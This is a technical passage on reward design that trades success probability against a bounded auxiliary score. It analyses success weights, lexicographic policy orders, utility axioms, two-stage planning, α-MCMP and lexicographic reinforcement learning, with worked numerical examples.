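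Their Theorem 3 shows that no single penalty for failure works for every problem. For any penalty D, they construct a problem where one action is certain to succeed but costs more than D, so giving up is better than taking it. A second action might fail, but its expected cost is lower than that of giving up. With D = 500, the certain action might cost 501 and the risky one 100, with a 50% chance of success. The risky action then costs 100 + 0.5 × 500 = 350 on average, so the agent chooses it over the action that always succeeds.

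This construction works only if costs can grow without limit, which an auxiliary score between 0 and 1 cannot do. Even so, Freire and Delgado point out that no fixed goal reward can make GUBS choose the most reliable policy in every problem. For any K, some problem has a δ small enough for a bounded auxiliary score to outweigh it.

### Rare failures

Even in ordinary tasks, the difference in success rate between two policies can be very small. Suppose a language model can check its answer before submitting it. The check uses 1% of the length limit, which reduces the auxiliary score by 0.01, and it prevents a failure in one attempt out of 1,000. Checking raises the expected score only if K × 0.001 is greater than 0.01, so K must exceed 10.

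| The check prevents a failure once in | K needed to keep the check |
|---|---|
| 100 attempts | More than 1 |
| 1,000 attempts | More than 10 |
| 10,000 attempts | More than 100 |
| 1,000,000 attempts | More than 10,000 |

As the failure gets rarer, the required K rises in proportion, because the check still lowers the score on every attempt. With K = 5, every success outscores every failure by at least 4 points, which is 400 times the penalty for the check, but the highest-scoring policy still skips it.

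Skipping one check of this kind barely reduces reliability, but a long task may call for many. Suppose there are 50 checks, each lowering the score by 0.01 and preventing a different failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. If K is below 10, the highest-scoring policy skips all of them and fails on about 5 more attempts in every 100.

The required weight is much lower if the model can tell when a check is useful. Suppose a warning sign appears in 1% of attempts, including all those the check would save. A policy that checks only after seeing the sign gives up an average of 0.0001 in auxiliary score and prevents the same failures, so for any K above 0.1 it is better than never checking.

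In some problems, the weight K would have to be extremely large for the most reliable policy to be chosen. In the river problem of Freire and Delgado, the bridge is 99 squares upstream of the waterfall. The agent could instead walk to the last square before the bridge and swim across. In the weakest current, it would drown only if it drifted 98 squares before moving three squares across, which has a chance of about 2 in 10^36. Swimming saves two of the 201 moves, but after that many moves the auxiliary score is so close to zero that the saving raises it by only about 4 × 10^−10. For the bridge to score higher, K would have to exceed 10^26. This threshold is finite, as the theory requires, but no designer would want a weight that large, because the extra reliability has no practical value.

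### Policies that vary smoothly

If policies can vary continuously, there may be no next-best policy at all. Suppose that a number θ between 0 and 1 describes how much a policy hurries. Its auxiliary score is θ and its success probability is p* − θ², with p* at least 0.25. The expected score is

J = K × (p* − θ²) + θ.

The slope of J with respect to θ is 1 − 2Kθ, so for any K of at least 1 the score is highest at θ = 1/(2K). The success probability there is 1/(4K²) below p*. This loss shrinks as K grows, but it is positive for every finite K. The table compares it with 1/K, the general limit on how far success could fall.

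| K | Best θ | Success lost, in percentage points | General limit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 1 |

Near θ = 0, hurrying slightly more barely lowers the success probability, because that probability is flat at its maximum, while the auxiliary score rises at its full rate. For example, increasing θ from 0 to 0.001 adds 0.001 to the auxiliary score and lowers the success probability by only a millionth, so it raises the combined score unless the weight K is at least 1,000. If K is that large, a smaller positive θ still raises the combined score.

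The same thing happens whenever the success probability peaks smoothly at a value that the policy can adjust in either direction, as it may for a robot's speed or the length of a model's reasoning. Unless the auxiliary score is also flat at that value, the highest-scoring policy is away from the peak for every finite K.

Neural networks make this relevant even to problems with finitely many states and actions. A network computes its action probabilities from adjustable numbers called parameters, and small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the policy. A finite threshold can still exist in this case. If a network controlled only the probability q of taking the robot's shortcut, the policy would gain 0.7q in auxiliary score and lose 0.2q in success probability. Both amounts are proportional to q, so the threshold would still be K = 3.5.

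The threshold can disappear when the same parameters control several decisions. Suppose a task includes two safety checks, and an attempt fails only if the agent skips both. Each skipped check adds 0.5 to the auxiliary score. An agent that remembers its first choice can skip exactly one check, so it always succeeds and scores 0.5. Skipping both adds another 0.5 but always fails, so any K above 0.5 gives invariance.

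Now suppose that the network receives the same input in both situations and has no memory of the first when it reaches the second. It must then skip each check independently with the same probability q. It fails with probability q² and earns an average auxiliary score of q, so this is the smooth family above with p* = 1 and θ = q. At K = 1, the best q is 0.5, which succeeds on 75% of attempts. At K = 10, the best q is 0.05, which fails on one attempt in 400.

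Without memory, the network has only two deterministic policies. Always checking scores K, and never checking scores 1. Always checking is the better of the two for any K above 1, but skipping occasionally scores 1/(4K) higher, which a comparison of only the deterministic policies would miss. The earlier argument about mixtures does not apply here because it assumes a single decision, at the start, about whether to skip both checks, while this policy tosses a separate coin for each check.

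Large networks have a kind of memory, since a language model's input includes the text it has already produced. But they still use one set of parameters for an enormous number of situations, and averaging two networks' parameters does not produce a mixture of their policies. A designer therefore cannot assume that a network's available policies include the corners of the polygon, or that some finite K will select the most reliable policy exactly.

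## What happens as the success weight grows without bound

In some problems, such as the smooth family above, no finite success weight makes the best policy exactly success-maximizing. But if the auxiliary score is bounded, raising the weight moves the best policy toward one that succeeds as often as possible and has the highest average auxiliary score among the policies that do.

### The limit

A lexicographic order ranks by one criterion and uses a second only to break exact ties, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of two words only when their first letters match. Here the first criterion is a policy's success probability and the second is its average auxiliary score. The lexicographic optimum is the policy ranked highest in this order. It succeeds with probability p* and has an average auxiliary score of A*.

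Let p_K and A_K be the success probability and average auxiliary score of a policy that maximizes the expected score at weight K. This policy scores at least as high as the lexicographic optimum, so

K × p_K + A_K ≥ K × p* + A*.

Since p_K cannot exceed p*, A_K must be at least A*. At every weight, then, the best policy's auxiliary score is at least as high as that of the lexicographic optimum. Rearranging also gives the earlier limit on lost success:

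p* − p_K ≤ (A_K − A*)/K ≤ 1/K.

Suppose that the best policies converge to a policy π as K grows, and that small changes in a policy cause only small changes in its success probability and average auxiliary score. Then π succeeds with probability p*, because the loss in success probability shrinks to zero. Its average auxiliary score is at least A*, because the best policy for each K averages at least A*. It cannot be higher than A*, because π is success-maximizing and no success-maximizing policy averages more than A*. So π is a lexicographic optimum.

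The proof also assumes that the set of policies is compact, which for policies described by finitely many numbers means that the set is bounded and contains its boundary. A best policy then exists at every K, and any sequence of best policies as K grows without bound has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. Different subsequences may converge to different policies, but every such limit is a lexicographic optimum.

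Raising K never makes the best policy less reliable. At each of two weights, the best policy scores at least as high as the best policy for the other weight. Adding these two inequalities gives

(larger K − smaller K) × (success at larger K − success at smaller K) ≥ 0.

In problems with a finite threshold for K, the best policy reaches the target once K exceeds the threshold. In the smooth family, the best policy gets closer to the target as K grows but never reaches it.

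The conditions can fail when attempts have no time limit. Suppose an agent can succeed by leaving a room at any moment, and its auxiliary score climbs toward 1 the longer it waits. Every policy that eventually leaves succeeds, and leaving later scores higher, but an agent that never leaves fails. So no policy is optimal for any K, and no lexicographic optimum exists. Limiting the number of steps removes the problem.

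Letting K grow without bound is also different from dropping the auxiliary score. Dividing every score by K gives 1 for success plus a/K, so the auxiliary part shrinks toward zero as K grows. But if two roads always get the robot to its destination and one is faster, the faster one scores higher at every finite K and is still chosen in the limit. A reward for success alone would rate the two roads equally.

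### One name for two orders

Researchers use "lexicographic" for both an order over single attempts and an order over policies. The order over attempts ranks every success above every failure and uses the auxiliary score to rank attempts within each group. Any success weight K above 1 produces this order.

A lexicographic order over policies compares average rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, order policies by their expected first reward and use the expected second reward only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives its learning algorithms the same goal. At K = 1.01, the robot's score ranks every attempt in lexicographic order, yet the shortcut still scores higher on average than the main road. The lexicographic order over policies puts the main road first because it succeeds 100% of the time, compared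 with 80% for the shortcut.

Both papers average discounted rewards, so if the first reward is for success, policies are ranked first by discounted success. In the earlier discounting example, this ranking selects the policy that fails 40% of the time. Ranking policies this way protects reliability only if the first criterion is the undiscounted probability of success.

A single number can express the order over attempts because success has only two values, so two separate ranges of scores are enough. No formula can do the same for the lexicographic order over policies if success probability can take any value from 0 to 1 and, at each probability, some policies have different auxiliary scores. Each probability would need its own range of numbers, and no two ranges could overlap. Each range would therefore contain a different fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), but there are more probabilities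 between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

### Recent rewards described as lexicographic

*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) applies a "lexicographical re-ranking" to a language model's sampled responses, placing correct responses above incorrect ones and sorting the correct ones into bins by length, shortest first. Within each bin, a separate reward model determines the order. This method ranks individual attempts, but it does not determine how much accuracy a policy may give up for shorter answers.

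*EvoIdeator* (2026), a method for training a language model to propose research ideas, does not even rank every successful attempt above every failed one. A judge model checks each idea against five primary items, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four secondary items, such as writing and length. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its "lexicographic" reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets, primary and secondary.

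An idea that meets all five primary items therefore earns 5, while one that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7. If the second idea were corrected to meet a fourth primary item, its reward would fall from 7 to 4. If success means meeting at least four primary items, successes score 4 or 5 and failures score up to 7, so the separation gap is −3.

The paper explains the second rule as a way to give more feedback early in training. In tests, the trained model's first drafts met about 1.5 of the five primary items on average, and its revised drafts met about 3.2. The untrained model's averages were about 1.1 and 2.7. Training improved scores on the primary items, but most of the ideas it rewarded probably fell under the second rule, which weights all nine items equally.

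Giving each primary item 5 points and each of the four secondary items 1 point would correctly rank single ideas by the number of primary items they meet, but it would not rank policies that way. A policy change that loses one primary item in 70% of ideas but gains all four secondary items in every idea loses 3.5 points on average and gains 4, so it raises the expected score.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, describe their reward for shortening a model's reasoning as a strict "correctness-first, length-second" hierarchy. They sample ten answers to each question and find the median length b of the correct ones. A correct answer of length n earns

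min(1, cos(πn/2b) + 0.8) if n is below b,

and every other answer earns 0. Correct answers shorter than the median therefore earn between 0.8 and 1, and those at or above it earn the same as wrong answers. The separation gap is zero. If only one of the ten answers is correct, its own length is the median, so it earns nothing and the question provides no signal for training.

At any budget b, a policy that is always right but whose answers are never shorter than b scores 0, while a policy that is right 10% of the time with short answers scores at least 0.08. The budget falls as the model's answers get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them continues. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 85.2% to 84.6% by step 16 of training, then dropped sharply after step 20. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of essential reasoning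 steps and stop training before it happens. At their chosen checkpoint, responses were 46% shorter and average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost unchanged, at 82.80% against 82.82%. Early stopping protected accuracy here, because further training would have kept rewarding shorter answers.

Another tested variant adds the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them. Correct answers then earn between 1 and 2 and wrong ones earn 0, so the separation gap is 1.

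| Reward | Failures | Successes | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoIdeator*, success meaning four or more primary items | 0 to 7 | 4 to 5 | −3 |
| Zheng and colleagues, multiplied | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, added | 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 |

The added version ranks every success above every failure, but its accuracy at step 16 was 80.83%, lower than the multiplied version's. This is weak evidence about which reward has the more reliable best policy, because both models were still early in training and changing the constant in the multiplied version from 0.8 to 0.4 lowered accuracy even more, to 79.79%.

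In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) rank policies by their average rewards, with correctness first. Their method trains specialist models. For each sampled answer, a student model learns from the specialist for the most important requirement that the answer fails. They call this a "local supervision heuristic" and do not claim that it finds the lexicographic optimum.

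For comparison, they trained a model with a gated reward, which gives credit for quality and conciseness only when the answer is correct. In the smaller of two experiments, accuracy on competition problems was 71.1% before training and 74.4% for their best specialist. The gated reward achieved about 70% of that gain, and their method about 103%. The standard errors on these percentages are about 14 and 16 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

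### The continuity axiom

An earlier example compared a slow but certain success with a fast policy that failed 10% of the time. More generally, suppose one policy always achieves a plain success, with an auxiliary score of 0. Another achieves an excellent success, with an auxiliary score of 1, but fails and scores 0 with probability ε. The second policy is a gamble, and it scores higher whenever

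ε < 1/(K + 1).

With K = 999, an agent that maximizes the expected score takes the gamble if the chance of failure, ε, is below 0.1%. An agent that follows the lexicographic order never takes the gamble if ε is above zero.

No other choice of scores avoids this. If a failure scores f, a plain success s and an excellent success e, with f < s < e, then a gamble that fails with probability ε and otherwise achieves an excellent success has a higher expected score than a certain plain success whenever ε is below (e − s)/(e − f). This threshold is positive for any finite scores in that order.

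Utility theory traces the conflict to one axiom. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if a first lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
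- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one is better.
- Continuity: if three lotteries are in order from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they match the expected value of some single score. The lexicographic order satisfies every axiom except continuity. It satisfies independence because mixing a third lottery into both options multiplies their differences in success probability and auxiliary score by the same positive factor. It violates continuity because a mixture of excellent success and failure is worse than plain success whenever the probability of failure, ε, is positive, and better when ε is 0, so no value of ε makes the two equally good.

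Continuity also matters within a single problem, even when a finite K selects the right policy as best. Suppose the robot has a third route, a scenic road that always gets it there, but too late to earn any auxiliary score. At K = 9, always taking the scenic road scores 9. Taking the shortcut on one day in 20 and the main road on the others succeeds 99% of the time and scores 9.045. The best policy is still to take the main road every day, which scores 9.1, but a policy that sometimes fails outranks one that never does. A larger K only reduces how often the robot can take the shortcut and still outrank the scenic road. At K = 999, the limit is about one day in 2,000.

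Skalse and Abate prove this in general for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Their Theorem 1 shows that a single reward can reproduce an order based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards does. By Corollary 2, no single reward reproduces the lexicographic order over all policies if at least two of the rewards are nontrivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. Without the scenic road, success and speed are opposites for the robot, because more of one always means less of the other. Any K above 3.5 then orders every mixture of the two routes correctly.

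Skalse and Abate acknowledge that expressing a single best policy is much easier than expressing a whole order. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes it optimal. They still ask for the whole order because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones. This is a good reason to care about misordered policies, but with a bounded auxiliary score, the 1/K limit applies to any misordered pair.

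### Scores with more than one entry

In 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out what expected utility theory becomes without its continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, preferences satisfy the other three axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by comparing lists of expected utilities lexicographically. An attempt's list could contain 1 for success or 0 for failure, followed by its auxiliary score a. Averaging each entry over a policy's attempts gives the policy's success probability and average auxiliary score.

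The theorem also describes which changes to the list leave every preference intact: multiplying each entry by a positive number, adding constants, and adding any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For instance, adding five times the success probability to the auxiliary entry changes no preference, because the auxiliary entry matters only between policies with equal success probabilities. Under a finite K, the same change would amount to raising K by 5.

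Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, gives a shorter proof for a special case. He applies the classical theorem to ordinary outcomes and adds outcomes that are "incommensurably preferable", meaning that any chance of one, however small, is better than anything ordinary. He also shows that a single number can represent a lottery's utility if infinite numbers are allowed. The hyperreals extend the real numbers to include numbers greater than every whole number. If I is one of these, a lottery's utility is I times the probability of the special outcome, plus the probability-weighted utility of the ordinary outcomes. K can then be literally infinite while the auxiliary score still counts.

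Herzberg's model has one special outcome above all the ordinary ones, so it fits partial credit, where all successes are equal and failures vary. Shakerinava and colleagues study the reverse, where one outcome is infinitely bad and the others vary. Under their Safety First condition, any lottery with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery with no chance of it.

If preferences among the safe outcomes satisfy the usual axioms and those outcomes are not all equally good, Theorem 5 shows that a utility vector with two entries is enough. Each safe outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility), and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). A lottery's first entry is its probability of safety minus 1, and its second entry breaks ties between equally safe lotteries. If every failure counts as the unsafe outcome, this is the lexicographic order for a bonus given only for success.

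Theorem 6 extends this to attempts with many events, assuming that past events do not affect preferences about the future. In the second entry, each event's reward counts in proportion to the probability that the rest of the attempt stays safe, so a bonus earned just before an inevitable catastrophe is worth nothing. By contrast, Mirchandani and colleagues' method for following instructions canceled bonuses after successes and kept them after failures.

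The best policies remain just as simple without continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite problem, some stationary deterministic policy is lexicographically optimal from every starting state. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step, based only on the current state. In their proof, they first keep only the actions that are best for the first entry, then choose among those by the second entry, and so on. In a constrained problem, where the designer maximizes one average subject to a limit on another, the best policy may have to randomize or depend on the starting state.

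The proof assumes that each entry discounts the future by a factor below 1. But Theorem 6 sets that factor to exactly 1 for safety, so the result does not strictly cover the paper's main case. The result still holds in that case if the second entry discounts the future, because an agent achieves its best chance of staying safe if it never takes an action that lowers that chance.

The same reasoning fails for reaching a goal without a time limit. In the waiting room, waiting never lowers the agent's best chance of success, but an agent that always waits never succeeds. If each step of waiting earns a small auxiliary reward, there is no best policy. Discounting success would restore one, but only by sacrificing some reliability for speed. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every endless attempt infinite cost. Their Theorem 6 then guarantees a deterministic policy that depends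 only on the current state, maximizes the chance of success, and has the lowest average cost of successful attempts among the policies that do so.

### Any cost for a tiny gain

The strictness of the lexicographic order is also the main objection to it. Theorem 1 of Freire and Delgado shows that for any cost, however large, and any gain in success probability, however small, there is a problem in which this order selects a policy that incurs more than that cost for less than that gain.

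In one version of the river problem, the bridge is 10,000 meters upstream, and the person can swim from any point along the way. Each stroke moves the swimmer one square across with probability 80%, and otherwise the current carries the swimmer one square toward the waterfall. Under the lexicographic order, the person must walk all the way to the bridge.

Most of that walk barely reduces the risk of drowning. Suppose the river takes three successful strokes to cross and the swimmer starts 20 squares above the waterfall. The swimmer drowns only if the current pushes them downstream 20 times before the third successful stroke, which has a probability of about 1.6 in a trillion. If a square is a meter long, walking the remaining 9,980 or so meters removes only that risk. Freire and Delgado gave GUBS a finite weight to avoid such choices.

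The order also limits the auxiliary score to breaking ties between policies with exactly equal success probabilities. A designer who estimates those probabilities from a sample of attempts can almost never confirm such a tie. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where one objective cannot be traded for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

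Some failures may be so bad that no saving can make up for them. In Kolobov and colleagues' Everest example, climbers may value their own lives infinitely, so no saving justifies a higher risk of death.

But this reasoning supports putting survival first, which can differ from putting success first. Suppose one plan reaches the summit 70% of the time and kills the climbers otherwise, while another reaches it 60% of the time and otherwise turns back safely. The success-first criterion of Kolobov and colleagues selects the first plan because it counts only whether the climbers reach the summit. Safety First, with death as the unsafe outcome, selects the second. The two orders always agree on which plan is more reliable only if every failure is fatal.

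## Putting success first without a large weight

A planner that knows the environment's probabilities can find the policies most likely to succeed, then choose the one with the lowest cost, without combining success and cost into one score. It can also set a minimum success probability and look for the lowest-cost policy that meets it. Both approaches are harder for a learning agent, which has only estimates of the environment's probabilities.

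### Two-stage planning

Kolobov and colleagues designed the algorithm Infinite-penalty Value Iteration for problems in which failure is infinitely bad. It takes as input a complete model of the task: the states, the goals, the actions and their costs, and the probability of every transition.

The first stage computes P*(s), the highest achievable probability of success from each state s. At a goal, P*(s) is 1. At any other state, each action has an average value of P* over its possible next states, and P*(s) is the highest of these averages. The algorithm starts with a guess for every state and applies this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing.

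The second stage discards dead ends and keeps only the actions that attain P*(s). It then replaces each remaining transition probability T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a leads from s to s′, with

T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′) ÷ P*(s).

This is the probability of the same move given that the attempt eventually succeeds. The new problem has no dead ends, so an ordinary cost-minimizing planner can solve it. The planner returns a policy that assigns one action to each state. This policy has the highest possible success probability and, among policies with that probability, the lowest average cost of a successful attempt.

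An example from Teichteil-Königsbuch, who published a very similar method in the same year, shows the calculation. At the start, an action with cost 1 reaches the goal 90% of the time and otherwise leads to a halfway state, where one last action, also with cost 1, succeeds half the time. P* is therefore 0.5 at the halfway state and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 at the start. After reweighting, the starting action leads straight to the goal with probability 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%, and to the halfway state with probability 5.3%. A successful attempt therefore costs 1 + 0.053 × 1, or about 1.05, on average. An alternative starting action with the same probabilities but a cost of 2 averages about 2.05, so the planner chooses the action with cost 1.

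The example also includes an action that gives the agent a reward of 1 but usually leads to a dead end, so it succeeds only 5% of the time. Its average cost over all attempts is −0.9, the lowest available, so a planner that minimized cost alone would choose it. The two-stage planner rules it out before comparing costs, and would do so however large the reward was.

This method can fail when a policy can loop. In the earlier waiting-room example, waiting for one step does not lower the best chance of success, so the filter keeps it. If waiting has a positive cost, the second stage rules it out. If waiting is free and the second stage starts with cost estimates of zero, the estimate for the start never rises above zero, and the resulting policy waits forever. Teichteil-Königsbuch's convergence theorem for finding the best policy therefore requires every step outside the goal to have a positive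 cost.

Loops can also mislead the first stage. If the initial guess for the start is too high, say 0.99, the update rule never corrects it, because waiting appears to preserve a 99% chance of success. Kolobov and colleagues find and eliminate such loops, which takes time. In their experiments, two-stage planning was slowest relative to the finite-penalty method on problems where the agent could avoid every dead end. When a problem has no dead ends, the software's initial guess of 1 for every state is already correct, but to confirm this the software must still trace every action consistent with that guess. Teichteil-Königsbuch's version starts with zero for every state except the goals, so its estimates approach P* from below. On his two grid worlds, it ran faster than the three planners he compared it with.

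### Which costs count

Equally reliable policies can differ in the cost of their successful attempts and of their failed ones. Kolobov and colleagues average cost over successful attempts only, as does Teichteil-Königsbuch. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) defines a criterion, Min-Cost given Max-Prob (MCMP), that averages cost over all attempts, including the cost a failed attempt incurs before it reaches a dead end.

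Suppose a drone has two routes, and each succeeds 80% of the time. Failures happen early on the coastal route and late on the valley route, but successful flights use fewer resources on the valley route.

| Route | Cost of a success | Cost of a failure | Average over successes | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Valley | 8 | 30 | 8 | 12.4 |

A planner that averages over successes chooses the valley, and MCMP chooses the coast. The drone is equally reliable either way.

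Roche and colleagues argue for counting only successful attempts. If a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds did nothing to put out the fire, and the operator cares only about how often and how quickly drones arrive. The argument is convincing when the aim is to minimize time to arrival. It is weaker when the aim is to minimize fuel or money, which failed attempts also use up.

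In one of Teichteil-Königsbuch's grid worlds, passing through a door can make the goal disappear, and two routes have the same chance of success. Standard planners with discounting found the best success probability, but because they also counted the costs of failed runs, they took the route with lower-cost failures, and their successful runs had far higher costs than necessary. They also counted costs after the goal had disappeared, which MCMP would not.

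A designer who uses a combined score makes the same choice, perhaps without noticing. As the success weight K grows, the combined score selects the policy with the best average auxiliary score, taken over all attempts if every attempt receives the auxiliary score, as in MCMP, or over successes if only successes receive it.

MCMP has a computational advantage because it can be written directly as a linear program. Trevizan and colleagues report that their methods ran up to about ten times as fast as the best earlier methods.

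### A minimum success probability

*α-MCMP* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) relaxes MCMP by requiring only a fraction α of the highest achievable success probability. This gives it α-strong priority, the guarantee described earlier for GUBS.

The inputs are again a complete model, plus α. A first linear program finds p* by maximizing the expected number of arrivals at a goal. A second one finds the policy. Its unknowns are x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and it minimizes the total of x(s, a) × the cost of a in s, subject to two conditions:

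- The agent acts in each state at most as many times, on average, as it enters that state. Beginning the attempt counts as entering the start once.
- The expected number of arrivals at a goal equals α × p*.

The policy then chooses each action in state s with probability proportional to x(s, a). Because the first condition uses "at most", the agent may stop in any state without penalty.

In the paper's example, one action always succeeds and costs 2, and another succeeds 95% of the time and costs 1. If the required success probability is 0.98, the program takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. This succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98 and costs 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average. Taking the first action 98% of the time and stopping immediately otherwise would also succeed with probability 0.98, but would cost 1.96 on average.

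No success weight makes this mixture the only best policy. If a policy's score is K times its success probability minus its average cost, the risky action scores higher for K just below 20, and the certain action scores higher for any K above 20. At K = 20, both actions and every mixture of them tie. Setting a required success probability instead lets the designer choose a particular mixture.

The method's weakness is that it never produces a policy more reliable than the designer requires. If a policy succeeds more often than required, giving up immediately on some attempts, at no cost, lowers its average cost. In another of the paper's examples, the certain action costs 101, the risky one costs 100, and α is 0.95. The cheapest solution takes the certain action on 95% of attempts and deliberately gives up at once on the rest, for an average cost of 95.95, even though the certain action costs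 only 1% more than the risky one. GUBS, with a success weight of 20 and the paper's utility function, always takes the certain action.

The paper compares the two methods on the river problem, a grid in which the agent may vanish, and a driving task with flat tires. For each α, GUBS used the smallest success weight that guarantees a success probability of at least α × p*. α-MCMP's policies always succeeded with exactly that probability, and GUBS's always did better. With one utility function, GUBS crossed the river about 7% of the time at α = 0.00001 and every time at α = 0.001 or more, whereas α-MCMP at α = 0.001 succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

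α is a lower limit for GUBS but a target for α-MCMP, so this does not show that GUBS is the better method. A designer who needs a particular success rate can get it directly from α-MCMP, whereas under GUBS the rate depends on the utility function. On the vanishing grid, most of the utility functions tested gave success probabilities near zero or near the maximum.

Roche and colleagues also set a minimum success probability, but they minimize the average cost of successful attempts, so giving up early doesn't lower it. Their algorithm starts by guessing this average. It scores each success as the guess plus a reward minus the actual cost, and each failure as 0. It finds the best policy for this score, revises the guess and the reward, and repeats until the guess is right and the policy meets the minimum. The algorithm therefore still uses a success weight, but calculates it.

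The method needs the whole-number costs and fixed budget mentioned earlier, and it can also use up all the permitted failures to save very little. Suppose the risky action costs 100, the alternative costs 101, and the minimum success rate is 95%. The method then takes the risky action every time, which saves 1 on each success and fails on one attempt in 20.

### Learning two criteria

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents two families of algorithms for agents that start without a model of the environment and learn by trial and error. Both take a small tolerance τ and a list of rewards in order of priority, such as success and then speed.

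The value-based algorithms keep a separate table for each reward, which estimates the total future reward for every action in every state. To choose an action, the agent first keeps those whose estimated success is within τ of the highest. Of these, it keeps the ones whose estimated speed reward is within τ of the highest, and picks one at random. Occasionally it tries any action at random, to keep learning. After each step, it moves each estimate toward the reward received plus the highest estimate for the next state. In one version, the speed update uses only next actions that pass the success filter.

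Theorem 1 of the paper shows that these algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy in finite problems if the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rates shrink suitably. Rewards can be undiscounted if every policy is certain to end the attempt, so the first criterion can be the plain probability of success. The theorem also requires the tolerance τ to be positive but smaller than the difference in true value between any two actions. Read literally, no τ meets this condition when two actions tie exactly, yet speed should matter only when actions tie in success. The argument works if τ is smaller than every nonzero difference. The paper notes that a designer generally cannot know this limit in advance.

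For larger tolerances, Proposition 1 limits the long-run loss in the first reward to τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1, which is no restriction on a success probability because it can never fall by more than 1. The loss can far exceed τ because the tolerance applies to each action separately. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and at each one the agent can move carefully with no risk or hurry with a 1% risk of failure. Hurrying once lowers the chance of success from 100% to 99%, which is within the tolerance. An agent that hurries at every step succeeds only about 61% of the time (0.99^50).

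Later work uses similar filters. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) plans with a known model and, for each objective in turn, keeps the actions within a small slack of the best. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes a tolerance that depends on the range of action values in each state, such as 10% of the difference between the best and the worst. The designer then doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards, but the tolerance is largest in the states where the choice of action matters most. If one action always succeeds and another always fails, a 10% tolerance accepts a third action that fails one time in ten.

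The policy-gradient algorithms adjust a network's parameters directly. They first raise average success until it stops improving and record the level reached. They then raise the speed reward while keeping success within τ of that level. A multiplier enforces this limit by growing whenever success falls below it. In practice, both stages run at once, with a slower learning rate for speed.

Each update is then an ordinary update on a weighted sum of the rewards. With two rewards, the weight on success relative to speed is

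(learning rate for success ÷ learning rate for speed) + multiplier.

The convergence proof requires the learning rate for speed to shrink faster than the learning rate for success, so the weight on success relative to speed grows without bound. The method therefore does use a large success weight, but the designer does not have to choose its final value. By Theorem 3, the method has the same optimality guarantee for each reward, in order of priority, as the underlying algorithm has for a single reward. With some algorithms, this guarantees only a local optimum, where small changes to the policy do not help but a very different policy might succeed more often.

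The paper tests three of its algorithms against three existing methods for constrained problems, with safety as the first criterion and performance as the second. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, all three lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe policies. In a grid with unsafe squares and some random movement, the value-based algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward for reaching the goal. The two policy-gradient algorithms earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the alternatives.

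The third task was to drive through a busy intersection. Every method crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but still learned to collect more reward for arriving. The paper describes this as failing gracefully. It also shows that a priority order has little effect when the agent cannot learn which actions are safer, because all actions then look about equally good on the first criterion and the agent chooses by the second.

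In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the multiplier with a projection that changes each update's direction so improving a lower-priority reward does not work against a higher-priority one. They prove convergence and a lower bound on how much each update improves the policy. The projection still depends on estimating which direction raises success, which is hard near a smooth peak in success probability because small changes to the policy barely affect success.

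*EvoIdeator* cites lexicographic reinforcement learning as the basis of its reward for research ideas, but it trains on a single number per idea, so these convergence results do not apply to it.

### Ties that no sample can confirm

All these learning methods have to decide whether two success probabilities are equal using only estimates. Suppose two policies each succeed exactly 90% of the time, and a designer tests each on 1,000 attempts. The standard deviation of the difference between the measured rates is about 1.3 percentage points, and the rates match exactly only about 3% of the time. If the designer always prefers the higher measured rate, chance determines the other 97% of comparisons, so the auxiliary score rarely matters. Exact matches become even rarer with more testing, falling to about 0.3% with 100,000 attempts per policy.

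Real differences are easier to detect, but small ones take many attempts. The table shows the number of attempts per policy at which the difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating it as real.

| Success probabilities | Attempts needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 100 |
| 90% and 89% | About 7,500 |
| 90% and 89.9% | About 720,000 |

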